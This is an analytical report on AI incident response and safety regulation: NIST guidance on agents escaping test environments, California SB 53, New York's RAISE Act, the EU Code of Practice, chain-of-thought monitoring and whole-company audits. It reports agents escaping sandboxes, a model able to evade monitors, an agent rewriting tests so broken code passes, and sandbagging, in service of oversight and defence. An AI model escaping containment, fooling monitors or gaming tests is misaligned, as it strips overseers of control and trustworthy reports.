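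The most detailed guidance came on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in "super intelligence" training and evaluation. That summer, several developers had reported that their models had escaped from test environments. The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov, requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications and all non-statutory documents. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has accordingly become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but the agencies use "SI agents" for agents that companies are already training and testing.

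The National Law Review reports that the agencies define an SI control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so obeying a command that an attacker hid in a web page counts as an instructed action. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

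The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Before a training run or test, operators assess the risks, give the agent only the access it needs and route its network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, runs should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. During the run, operators watch the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. They place decoys, called canaries, to catch agents that go where they should not. They also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses.

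If something goes wrong, the operator shuts down the agent, pauses similar ones, cancels any credentials they obtained and keeps the evidence. Before restarting, the operator rebuilds from verified copies and checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The operator also notifies affected parties, meets its legal reporting duties and, where appropriate, informs the public.

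In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices offer little to organizations that agents break into. He also points out that the practices' list of monitoring layers omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act on other people's systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in better security, but his point is useful because a victim's own logs provide evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The practices do call for developers to notify victims, but this helps only after the developer has noticed the incident.

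### Why incident response needed changing

NIST warns that incident response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organizations apply them to AI, as quoted by MeriTalk. The warning comes from NIST's report on a workshop of 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants. It suggests that even managerial duties that seem independent of the technology, such as taking charge of an incident, containing the damage, finding the cause and writing a report, may not fully carry over to AI.

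US agencies and companies have long used NIST's guide SP 800-61, first published in 2004, to respond to cybersecurity incidents. NIST (2025) finalized the latest revision in April 2025. At the workshop, Nelson (2026) noted in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that AI fits the guide's working definition of an incident when the AI is the victim or target. In an abstract for the same event, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote that each phase of the traditional response "requires rethinking" when the asset under attack is a model or an agent (NIST, 2026).

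When an office laptop picks up a virus, a technician can disconnect it, copy the disk for investigators and restore the machine from a backup. ExecutiveGov's summary of the workshop's findings says that isolating one computer may not be enough with an agent, because the agent can reach many tools and connected services. Ordinary monitoring may miss a change in the model's behaviour. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the incident, since an AI system can respond differently to similar conditions, and the records they need may belong to a supplier. Participants also warned that an incident could unfold faster than people could react.

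Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly writes in its guidance on incident response that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover decisions whose reasons no one can observe or abnormal behaviour that no one can control. It suggests that organizations could, as a result, shut down far more than they need to because they cannot tell how far an incident has spread.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61, possibly in two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The May slides in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) already separated these two topics. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines.

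### What NIST kept and what it added

NIST left the core text, including all 72 subcategories, unchanged and supplemented it with more detailed guidance for generative models and agents. The table sorts that guidance by function. Placing the October practices required judgement because they build on SP 800-61 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

| Function | In the 2023 text | Added since |
|---|---|---|
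| Govern | Leaders take responsibility for decisions about risk | Senior leaders approve the start and restart of training runs; outside auditors assess the controls |
| Map | The organization identifies uses, limits and effects | Twelve generative AI risks; a defined scope of action for each agent |
| Measure | The organization tests systems and monitors them in use | Ways to trace generated content; decoys for agents; attacks on the monitors themselves |
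| Manage | Staff can deactivate a failing system and recover from incidents | Automatic shutdown of the agents involved and a pause for similar ones; preserved model weights; checks before a restart |

The additions under Govern mostly apply existing duties to new situations. For example, an executive who was already responsible for AI risks now also decides whether a training run may resume. The additions under Measure and Manage include techniques that a reader could not have worked out from the 2023 text. The instruction to "deactivate" is clear enough for a loan-scoring model on one server, but it is much harder to carry out for hundreds of agents with copied credentials.

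The history therefore partly supports the argument that process-based standards still apply to new AI architectures. The organizational layer carried over, but testing and incident response both needed new technical content. Proponents of the argument tend to count incident response among the managerial duties that carry over unchanged.

The new guidance also took time. The Generative AI Profile came out nearly 20 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For agents, the delay depends on the starting point. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. The joint guidance on adopting agents appeared about 15 months after Operator, and the October practices appeared nearly 21 months after Operator. The October practices came about three and a half years after Auto-GPT, an experimental agent program, became popular in spring 2023. But they came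 only about three months after the first disclosures of escaped agents in July 2026, so NIST and its partners could work quickly once there were incidents to learn from.

Two cases are too few for a forecast, but they suggest that the developer of a new kind of system should expect to work under general duties for a year or two, without technical guidance written for that kind of system.

### The forklift system under Measure

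As worded, all 22 subcategories of Measure would apply to the forklift company. To meet the most demanding one, the company would have to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when it meets something beyond its knowledge.

Suppose the company tolerates one serious injury per million operating hours. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *N* hours is e^(−*rN*). Setting this to 5% gives *N* ≈ 3/*r*, so the company would need about three million hours without a serious injury to be 95% confident that it had met its target. A fleet of 500 forklifts, each running 6,000 hours a year, would take a year to log that many hours.

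This calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the forklift, which is why measuring outcomes transfers well. But the calculation assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for a system that learns every day. The company could freeze the learning while it gathers evidence, or find a way to show that each change is too small to matter. The Measure function gives no method for the second option. NIST recognized the problem in 2023, when it wrote that hidden risks may grow as AI systems "adapt and evolve".

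Another subcategory calls for an explanation of the model. The company could show an assessor the futures the planner predicted, perhaps as video. This would help explain why the planner sped up in an aisle it wrongly predicted would be empty, but not why it went ahead after correctly predicting a collision.

Under Measure, organizations should also document the risks they cannot measure and consider other ways of tracking them. This is sensible, and more honest than inventing a score. But the forklift company could follow much of Measure conscientiously and still not know how to test for the dangers it has documented.

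NIST has acknowledged this weakness repeatedly. In 2023 it noted the lack of agreed methods for measuring AI risk, and in the 2024 profile it called the science of AI measurement and safety generally immature. In March 2026 NIST (2026) reported on monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature review. It still found gaps, and repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

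In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for basic arithmetic, and can be listed by a procedure, it leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument is so abstract that it probably does not depend on the system being a language model, and its conclusion suits a system that keeps learning. The forklift company could take the proof as a reason not to rely on a single test at release, but it would still have to decide what to monitor.

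The October practices would fit the company better than their title suggests. Their examples of control incidents include unauthorized use of physical actuators, the parts that make a machine move. They also recommend that operators recover from an incident during training without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making it harder to detect. This advice would apply throughout the working life of a system that keeps learning after release. The practices also call for rebuilding from a verified copy, which would erase whatever the forklifts had learned since the company last verified one. Because no one gives the planner instructions in words, the company would have to decide which bad manoeuvres are uninstructed actions and which are ordinary errors.

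### Effectiveness and revision

In the 2023 text, NIST left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy, to future work. In June 2026, the project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, listed profiles, a playbook and a roadmap, but no such evaluation. The framework's survival through two changes in technology is therefore evidence that organizations can keep using it, but not that using it prevents harm.

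NIST is revising the core text but had not released a new version as of August 2026. Its resource centre cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One of the six categories under Govern concerns workforce diversity, so this instruction affects the organizational layer, which had needed the least technical updating. That layer can evidently change for political reasons without any change in the technology. NIST also expects to hold a formal review with outside experts by 2028, which could address agents more directly.

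### Laws that reward following the framework

Some states have given companies a legal reason to use the framework. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, recognized the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which would let a company avoid liability by proving certain facts. Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the Act in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on that provision.

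Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, provides narrower protection. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized risk framework for AI. The October practices are voluntary and have no such legal status, but the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably.

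The Texas law refers to the Generative AI Profile, which covers one kind of technology and would fit the forklift company poorly. The law also accepts other recognized frameworks, which solves most of that problem because the company could cite the core NIST text or ISO/IEC 42001. NIST issues no certificate of compliance, so a court would have to decide what substantial compliance means for a framework that lets users choose among its subcategories and set their own risk tolerance.

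## Published safety frameworks as legal duties in California, New York and the EU

California, New York and the EU have the largest AI developers write their own safety frameworks, whereas Texas offers some protection to a company that follows a framework somebody else wrote. In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, which results will make it act, and what safeguards it will then use.

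Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul more companies promised to do the same. A company that ignored its own framework risked bad publicity but no specific penalty. California changed this with SB 53, in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

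The state enforces the commitments in a company's safety framework but leaves much of their content to the company. Suppose a company writes that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. If the company skips the test before a release, it breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If it had written only that it would consider outside testing, skipping the test might have been legal.

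### What the three texts require

The framework duty in California's SB 53 applies to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Both SB 53 and New York's law cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, so a system that keeps learning could pass the threshold after its release.

A Californian framework must cover ten topics. It must explain how the company uses recognized standards, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, and reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. It must also address outside assessors, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights, critical incidents, internal governance, and risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

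These topics all concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

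Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a model must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the agent break-ins of July 2026 would have had to qualify on other grounds. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

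New York has copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will register large developers, charge them for its costs, and write further rules, which could require them to send it their frameworks.

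New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it closer to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text does not. It also leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois has since made third-party audits mandatory.

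The EU regulates less directly. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to such models). A provider can show that it complies by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose Safety and Security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. Signing is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance another way. Even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

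The Code prescribes more of a framework's content than either state law does. A signatory divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, justifies which tiers it considers acceptable, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains an equivalent restriction.

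The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. It receives each signatory's unredacted framework and a report on each model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, a single $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's revenue threshold.

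### Which duties name a model

The table sorts the main duties by what they presuppose. It omits the prefix 22757 from SB 53's section numbers. Numbers for the Code refer to its measures unless marked otherwise.

| What the developer must do | Where | What the duty presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Set up internal governance for risk | SB 53 .12(a)(9); RAISE 1421(1)(i); Code 8.1 | An organization |
| Give the people responsible for risk enough resources | Code 8.2 | An organization |
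| Describe how it uses outside assessors | SB 53 .12(a)(5); RAISE 1421(1)(e) | An organization |
| Review the framework yearly and explain changes | SB 53 .12(b); RAISE 1421(2); Code 1.3 | An organization |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | SB 53 .13(c); RAISE 1422(3); Code 9.3 | An organization |
| Send officials summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53 .12(d); RAISE 1422(2) | An organization |
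| Avoid false statements about risk or compliance | SB 53 .12(e); RAISE 1421(4) | An organization |
| Protect whistleblowers | California Labor Code 1107.1; Code 8.3 | An organization |
| Set capability thresholds and test against them | SB 53 .12(a)(2); RAISE 1421(1)(b); Code 3.2 and 4.1 | Fixed weights, so that results stay valid |
| Report on a model when it comes out | SB 53 .12(c); RAISE 1421(3); Code, Commitment 7 | A release date |
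| Report again after a substantial change | SB 53 .12(c); RAISE 1421(3); Code 7.6 | Distinct versions with fixed weights |
| Secure the weights | SB 53 .12(a)(7); RAISE 1421(1)(g); Code, Commitment 6 | Stored weights; in the state laws, also a release date |
| Justify treating a model as no riskier than an earlier one | Code, Appendix 2 | Fixed weights in both models |
| List supported languages, or topics the model should refuse | SB 53 .12(c)(1)(D); RAISE 1421(3)(a)(iv); Code 7.1 | A model that uses words |
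| Give outside evaluators the model's reasoning, where available | Code 3.5 | Readable reasoning |

Sorting the duties required judgement, because several in the upper half, such as summarizing internal risks, also depend on test results. The duties that need the least adjustment concern people and authority. For example, a signatory can partly meet the Code's duty on responsibilities by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who is not involved in research or product development.

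Most of the duties in the lower half would still apply if the architecture changed. The Code requires tests that are "appropriate for the model" and at least state of the art, though the state of the art might be poor for a new kind of system. Some entries would fit a new system poorly. For example, a company whose system plans movements from video could meet a requirement to list supported languages by reporting that it supports none.

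Samwald and colleagues also anticipated changes in architecture. A signatory has to reassess its framework if it expects that a material change in how it develops models will make their risks unacceptable. Model reports should also cover, for example, new architectures that substantially improve capabilities or efficiency. The AI Office should therefore hear about such a change from the companies, which is better than learning of it from the press. It would still need staff who could tell how the change affected the old tests.

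### When a system that keeps learning is released

A planner built only for forklifts would fall outside all three texts, because they cover general-purpose models. SB 53 applies only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The forklift company might later grow past $500 million in revenue and train a general version of its system for ports, hospitals and building sites, using enough computation to qualify. That version would fit SB 53's definition of an AI model, which covers systems whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

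SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. If the first port receives the system on 1 March, the company must publish its report by then. But the definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A trial at the port could fall under this exclusion even if the system moved real containers. When a system learns from every customer, commercial use also develops it, so it is hard to distinguish a trial from a release.

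By 2 March the system has already changed slightly. The company must issue a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version", and its own framework must explain how it decides which changes are substantial. The company could count any change that shifts performance on a fixed set of safety tests by more than 5%. It could instead count only new software that its engineers install, in which case a year of learning might never trigger a report. SB 53 does not clearly rule out this weaker definition.

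The Code handles continual change better. A signatory must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points it can define by time, computing power or what the model can access. It must also update its report if the model's capabilities change materially, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. If it deliberately changes a model, it must finish a full reassessment before the changed model reaches customers. It is unclear whether this rule covers what a system learns automatically overnight, since the signatory chose to let the system learn but not what it learned. A full reassessment every morning would be impossible, so the signatory would probably have to release changes in batches or argue that the rule does not apply.

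A pre-release evaluation could at least test how the system learns as well as its state on the day of release. The company could let 50 copies each learn for six simulated months in a different port, then test them all. If none became dangerous, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such copies would. That would still allow nearly 30 dangerous machines in a fleet of 500, assuming each learned separately and the simulated ports resembled real ones. Testing more copies would lower the figure, but the company would also need to limit what the system could learn and be able to restore an earlier state.

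This evidence can go in the model report required by the Code, which must explain why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For the port system, one condition might be an average prediction error above a stated level. Someone would have to monitor the error, and the condition would be useful only if the error rose before the danger appeared.

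### A safeguard that depends on readable reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a person or another model monitor these steps for signs of trouble. If an agent writes that it will edit a test file so that its broken code appears to pass, the monitor can flag the plan before the agent acts. This works only if the system reasons in words and those words reflect enough of the computation that drives its behaviour.

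OpenAI has relied on this safeguard and tried to preserve it. In 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper that called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in the model card for GPT-6 Astra "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

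In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows ability more than inclination. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its tests suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it reported an unflattering result that it could have described more gently.

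The architecture may or may not be the cause. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a variant of the usual language-model design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This can let the model do more of its work in internal numbers, without writing it out as text. Several safety experts told Fortune that the design had not necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. They were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

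SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't mention legible reasoning. If a developer's framework promises to monitor it, the developer must keep the promise or revise the framework and publish the new version, with reasons, within 30 days. The Code gives monitoring hidden reasoning as an example of how to watch a model after release, and less legible reasoning as an example of what a signatory should report, but it doesn't require reasoning to stay legible. OpenAI could therefore meet all its reporting duties while one of its main safeguards became much less useful.

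The port system would have no written reasoning to monitor. The Code requires companies to share such reasoning with outside evaluators only where it is available, so the company would comply without sharing any. The company would have to find a substitute for written reasoning, and none of the three texts describes one.

### The developer sets the standard

Under SB 53, a strict framework is easier to violate than a loose one. If one company promises to stop training at a specific test result and another promises to "take appropriate steps", the Attorney General could more easily prove a breach by the first. Similarly, in Coglianese and Lazer's decision model, a firm that must act on its findings has reason to look less hard. SB 53 limits how empty a framework can be by requiring it to address all ten topics, but it doesn't set how low thresholds or how strong safeguards must be.

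Outside researchers have tried to judge the frameworks' quality. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compared companies' voluntary commitments with a draft of the Code. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, late 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

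The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company put a number on the risk it would tolerate, set thresholds for pausing development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. The scores depend on which criteria the researchers chose, and they graded only documents, so a company could be safer or less safe in practice than its score suggests. Still, the study shows how much a framework could leave out shortly before SB 53 gave such documents legal force.

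A developer can also change its framework. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge in the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That exception covers close races, when the pledge would have mattered most, although one can reasonably argue that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue.

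SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days. Critics can then examine the change, but the law gives no official the power to refuse it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a weaker framework would still have to be state of the art, and the signatory could still proceed only if the risks were acceptable. The signatory writes the criteria for acceptability but must justify them to the AI Office.

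An early dispute under SB 53 concerned what OpenAI's framework required. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating required safeguards to keep the model from acting against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

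OpenAI denied this. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability came with an ability to work autonomously over long periods. It said indirect tests and its own experts' judgement had not shown such an ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

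OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, interpreted it, and ran the tests that its interpretation required. A court could interpret the sentence differently, but only if the Attorney General brought a case. Still, The Midas Project could make a specific allegation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model. Before SB 53, a similar discrepancy could not have led to a penalty under a frontier-AI law.

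### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as requiring advanced AI systems to be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave developers less certain about what is required and make more work for the regulator.

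They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles and add rules as knowledge improves. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties should watch closely how companies apply the principles, and governments should urgently build expertise. The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them, although their incentives differ from the public interest. It also assumes that regulators lack expertise and information but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, more rules may be preferable from the start.

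California has adopted the principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but little of the oversight. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries, but SB 53 does not task it with judging whether a framework is adequate. New York's new office can write rules and charge developers for its work, which brings the state closer to the recommendation. The EU is closest, since the AI Office can compare unredacted frameworks from several companies and question companies about weak ones, though how well it does this depends on its staff.

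Schuett and colleagues also point out that different requirements may need different levels of detail. Deadlines for reporting incidents are already precise rules, and a change of architecture is no reason to loosen them. But by the time regulators know enough to prescribe tests for language models, a new kind of system may have appeared that they know too little about to prescribe tests for. That lack of knowledge was the reason to start with principles.

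A detailed rule tied to one architecture can still be useful because it discourages developers from switching to another. If regulators required the most capable models to reason in text that people can read, a developer could not switch to opaque reasoning without breaking the rule or persuading regulators to amend it. The port system could not comply, so regulators would need to exempt it or require some other way to inspect its plans. This would inconvenience its developer, but it would make regulators consider a substitute before release.

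## Audits of whole AI companies

Under California and New York law, officials rely mainly on a developer to tell them whether it has followed its own framework. An outside audit would give them a second source. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover a whole company, including its unreleased models, its computers and how its managers decide what to release. The paper found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user did. Evaluators mostly examined models rather than the organizations behind them, and worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case.

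The proposal has 48 co-authors, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argued for attaching legal duties to companies. Some of the others work for organizations that might win business if audits became common, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and UL Solutions, which certifies products.

### What an auditor would examine

The auditor would verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used for a training run. It would also evaluate things that require measurement or analysis, such as how well a model writes malicious code or how managers handle a failed safety test. The auditor would compare the results with the company's own policies, the law and industry best practices. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence.

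Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company because an auditor who is right about one model can still be wrong about its developer. They call this an abstraction error. The maker of the port system could cause one by submitting its best-tested crane controller while running an experimental version with wider permissions in its own yard. It might also have the controller audited with a low speed limit, then raise the limit the following week. Two components that are safe separately might be dangerous together. For example, the planner might slow a crane when people are near, and a scheduling program might respond to the slow crane by sending more trucks into the lane. The company might also protect its customers' logins well but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server, so a thief could copy them and run the system without its safeguards.

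Auditors would examine the company's models, the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware records can reveal a large training run the company had not mentioned. Interviews help auditors decide how far to trust the documents. If engineers describe skipping a release check to meet a deadline, auditors have reason to doubt the signed checklists.

Each audit finding would also state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and would lapse or be downgraded when those conditions changed. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor the behaviour of released systems continuously. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

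A finding tied to one version of the port system's weights would no longer apply as soon as the system learned something. The auditor would need to tie the finding to a condition that can hold while the system learns, such as a speed limit enforced by separate software that the learning process cannot alter.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on trust. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

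| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system through its interface; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
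| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with full access to all models | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also chips, buildings and tamper-evident logs | No one has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Uncertain; perhaps late 2027 |

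An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is little evidence about the company's other systems. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. The auditor could then confirm that the company followed its release procedure for that model. Audits at both levels can catch mistakes, and AAL-2 audits can also catch carelessness, but neither is designed to catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditor.

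AAL-3 auditors could confirm that the company had run no undisclosed training above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control for this level because they think the United States and China might one day need to verify each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. The best audits at the start of 2026 therefore still relied heavily on what the company told the auditors.

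### One claim at two levels

Suppose the maker of the port system claims that the system "cannot reach outside networks during training". An AAL-1 auditor has three weeks to check this. The company supplies a signed statement from its head of infrastructure, a network diagram, and a test environment that it says matches the computers used for training. The auditor tries to contact an outside server from the test environment, fails, and asks staff who is able to change the firewall rules. The auditor can report that they found no way out of the test environment and that the company says the training computers, which the auditor has not examined, have the same settings.

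An AAL-2 audit would last several months. The auditor would use records of computing use to list the computer clusters used for training, then choose which ones to examine. The evidence would include firewall settings copied directly from those machines, network logs from a sample of training runs, incident reports, and containment tests that the auditor had repeated. The auditor would also ask engineers about temporary exceptions, such as a connection someone opened overnight to download software. An undocumented connection in the logs would reveal a gap between policy and practice that the AAL-1 audit missed.

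The auditor could still miss such a connection by looking at the wrong runs. Suppose the company carried out 200 training runs in a year and left a connection open in four of them. An auditor who examined 20 runs at random would have about a 65% chance of missing all four, and would have to examine 105 to bring that chance below 5%. Software could search the logs of all 200 runs if the company allowed it, but would find only the connections that the logs recorded.

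The company claimed that the system could not reach an outside network, but even complete logs would show only that it did not. To support the company's claim, the auditor would have to rule out every unknown flaw in the network software, which even AAL-4 does not guarantee. The company could make a narrower claim that an auditor can check, for example that its training clusters block all outgoing connections except those on a published list.

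The words "during training" are also ambiguous, because the port system keeps learning in customers' ports, where it may need the local network. If the company means only training before release, it should say so. Otherwise an auditor could correctly verify the claim for the company's own computers, and readers would wrongly assume it also covered the machines in the ports.

### How well each level would transfer

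In the network example, most of the evidence would transfer to a new architecture even at higher levels, where the auditor looks deeper into the model, because firewall settings and logs look much the same whatever system is being trained. Testing whether the system would try to escape is harder. An auditor can tell a language-model agent to escape and watch what it does. But the port system takes no written instructions, so the auditor would have to build a simulation in which the system could reach its goal only through an outside connection.

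At AAL-1, some of the access that Brundage and colleagues list already assumes a language model, including access to the model's chain of thought and its logits (in a language model, the scores it gives to each possible next piece of text). At AAL-2, auditors also use the model's internals to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and develop statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. Two copies of the port system might fail such a comparison only because they had learned in different ports.

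AAL-3 adds extensive interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. Interpretability methods for language models might be of little use for a planner that learns from video. AAL-3 also relies on software that detects changes in behaviour. This software would constantly raise alarms about a system that is supposed to change.

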